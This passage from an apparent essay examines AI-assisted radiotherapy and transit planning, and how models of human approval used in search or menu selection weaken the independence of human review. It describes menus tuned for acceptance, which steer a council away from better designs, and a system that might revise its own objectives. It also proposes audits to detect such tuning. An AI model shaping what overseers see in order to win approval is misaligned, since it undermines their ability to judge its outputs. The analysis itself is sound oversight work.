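All of the average gain came from IMRT. For VMAT, the planning software settles on the beam shapes early in each run, and the agents could change the objectives only between runs. Maniscalco and colleagues think this may partly explain the difference.

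The 89.8% is the average for the best of each patient's five plans, judged by the same score. The fifth plans averaged 86.0%, less than one percentage point above the clinical plans. A hospital could also keep the best of five, so 89.8% fairly describes what the system can do, but most of its lead over the clinical plans comes from selecting plans by their score.

Making all five plans took an average of 101 minutes and cost about $2 in language model fees. The hospital's usual 53 hours is elapsed time, so it doesn't show how many hours of work the system would save.

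The score leaves out most of what makes a tradeoff difficult. If the limit on an organ's average dose is 26 gray, plans that deliver 25.9 and 10 gray both pass, while plans that deliver 26.1 and 40 gray both fail. Reducing a dose that is already below its limit doesn't improve the score, so a plan can score the same as another plan that dominates it. Every criterion also counts equally, so exceeding a limit for the spinal cord lowers the score by the same amount as exceeding one for the bladder.

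The researchers did report organ doses separately, and these were mostly the same or lower in the AI plans; the maximum dose to the spinal cord, for example, barely changed. But they acknowledge that physicians express some wishes only in conversation, and that experienced planners understand others without being told. A plan could therefore meet every written criterion and the physician could still like it less. Blind comparisons like those in the prostate study would test more directly which plans physicians prefer.

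### Hard choices at high speed

Wang thinks handing every hard choice back to a person, as Chang proposes, would probably be as impractical in trading, healthcare and military uses as in driving. If a car chose a path ten times a second and one choice in a hundred was hard, it would have to ask its driver every ten seconds.

Wang considers two alternatives: the software could pick at random, or it could revise its own objectives until it had a preference, as people sometimes do. Picking at random is fast and takes little computation, but it seems inappropriate when a lot is at stake. Wang thinks no existing system can revise its objectives the way people can, and worries that a system with this ability might adopt objectives its developers never wanted. Still, Wang sees some reason to try this approach if asking a person and picking at random are both unsuitable.

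The best reply is that people can choose a rule instead of deciding each case, as with liver allocation. The prostate hospitals did this on a smaller scale. People can take as long as they need to choose the rule, and the software can then apply it at any speed without having to revise its own objectives.

A rule chosen for typical cases may be wrong for an unusual one. Wang's proposed set of slightly different weightings could help identify such cases. When the weightings lead to different choices, the software can ask someone to decide if time allows, or otherwise follow the agreed rule and record the case for review. A radiotherapy department might then look closely at three patients out of twenty instead of all of them or none. The software would have to compare weightings to find these cases. Wang argues that a language model's uncertainty about its answer is not enough, because it can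 also be high when options are equally good or information is missing.

A defender of Chang could still object that committing to a policy is different from committing to a choice about a particular patient. This objection is somewhat persuasive for a clinic, where a doctor can stop and think about the patient, but much less so for a car that has to choose a path immediately.

### How human models get back in

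A frontier was supposed to let a system work without a model of the people it serves, so that their approval would be independent evidence that its designs are good. Most of the methods above make that approval less independent.

Objectives reveal some information about people. *Thoughts on Human Models* observes that even an abstract puzzle reveals a little about whoever designed it. A system told to minimize journey time can infer that people travel and dislike delays, and one given dose limits can infer which organs physicians worry about. These inferences do little harm to an audit, because they don't reveal which faults a reviewer would miss. The risk is greater if a system that models people also translates their vague wishes into objectives, since its model of them could then influence everything that follows.

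Learned preferences range from harmless to serious. The prostate hospitals' calibration is a short list of weights that staff can read and change. Gao and colleagues' network, by contrast, predicts whether people will say yes or no, which makes it an early version of the essay's example of a human model. They suggest using these predictions to guide automatic planning towards the plan most likely to be approved.

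Jafar and Jia propose a complete planning system along these lines. One part would evaluate plans against clinical guidelines, practical requirements and each physician's preferences, which it would learn from plans the physician had approved. It would prioritize the plans most likely to be approved. Another part would use reinforcement learning to learn to make plans, with a reward based on these evaluations. The physician would still make the final decision.

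Using a model of physician approval in the search for plans could save time, because physicians sometimes reject plans that meet every guideline but don't suit their priorities. But Kumar and Garrabrant expect a model of approval to do the most damage when it is part of the search, and using one there would make the physician's "yes" weaker evidence that the plan was good.

A language-model interface can also influence the choice, because the model has learned about people from their writing. ParetoChat and LILO limit the model's influence by leaving the search to conventional software. The model can't change a bad design's cost to make it look cheap, but it still describes the options and can influence which ones people see. In Maniscalco and colleagues' system, the language model helps steer the search.

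A useful frontier system will therefore always contain some information about people. But its developers can keep predictions of approval out of the search and the selection of options to display. Conventional optimization software already meets this more modest goal.

### Menus tuned for acceptance

Even if the search for designs doesn't depend on predicted preferences, the choice of which designs to show may. Suppose the transit planners can show the council only two designs. If they choose the pair with the best directed coverage, which measures how much better an omitted design can be than its nearest substitute, they show A and C. But suppose software trained on past votes predicts a 70% chance of acceptance for A, 60% for B, 40% for C and 10% for D. If it shows the two designs most likely to be accepted, the council sees A and B.

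Both menus contain only frontier designs, and the council would probably be happy to vote on either. The largest gap in directed coverage is 0.25 for the menu of A and C but 0.75 for the menu of A and B, because B is 18 minutes slower than D. Given A and B, the council might approve B without learning that a much faster system was possible. Its vote would then go into the records as further evidence that councils like cheap, slow systems, much as hospital archives contain only the plans that physicians approved.

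An auditor with access to the full frontier could recompute the menu from the published selection rule and look for differences. The auditor could also rerun the software on the same designs with invented voting records from a council that strongly prefers speed. A menu built for coverage would still contain A and C, but one tuned for acceptance would change to C and D.

This test can miss tuning that happened during the search. If the search rewarded approval, it may never have produced designs that councillors dislike, in which case even a fair selection rule couldn't choose them. The auditor would need another team to run the search without the voting records and check whether it finds good designs that the original search missed.

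Planners can also tune a menu without any model of the council, by trying several geometric rules over the years and keeping whichever one produced the menus the council approved most often. Each menu would still match its published rule and pass the test with invented records, so to catch this, the auditor would need to know which rules the planners had tried and why they dropped them. It would be simpler to require planners to commit to a rule before they see how anyone reacts.

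Some menus should depend on the council. If councillors state a range of acceptable prices for a minute, the software can reasonably narrow the menu to fit, and a council with a different range should get a different menu. The auditor therefore also has to check whether councillors stated the preference themselves, in which case they can see and change it, or the software predicted it from their past votes, possibly without their knowledge.
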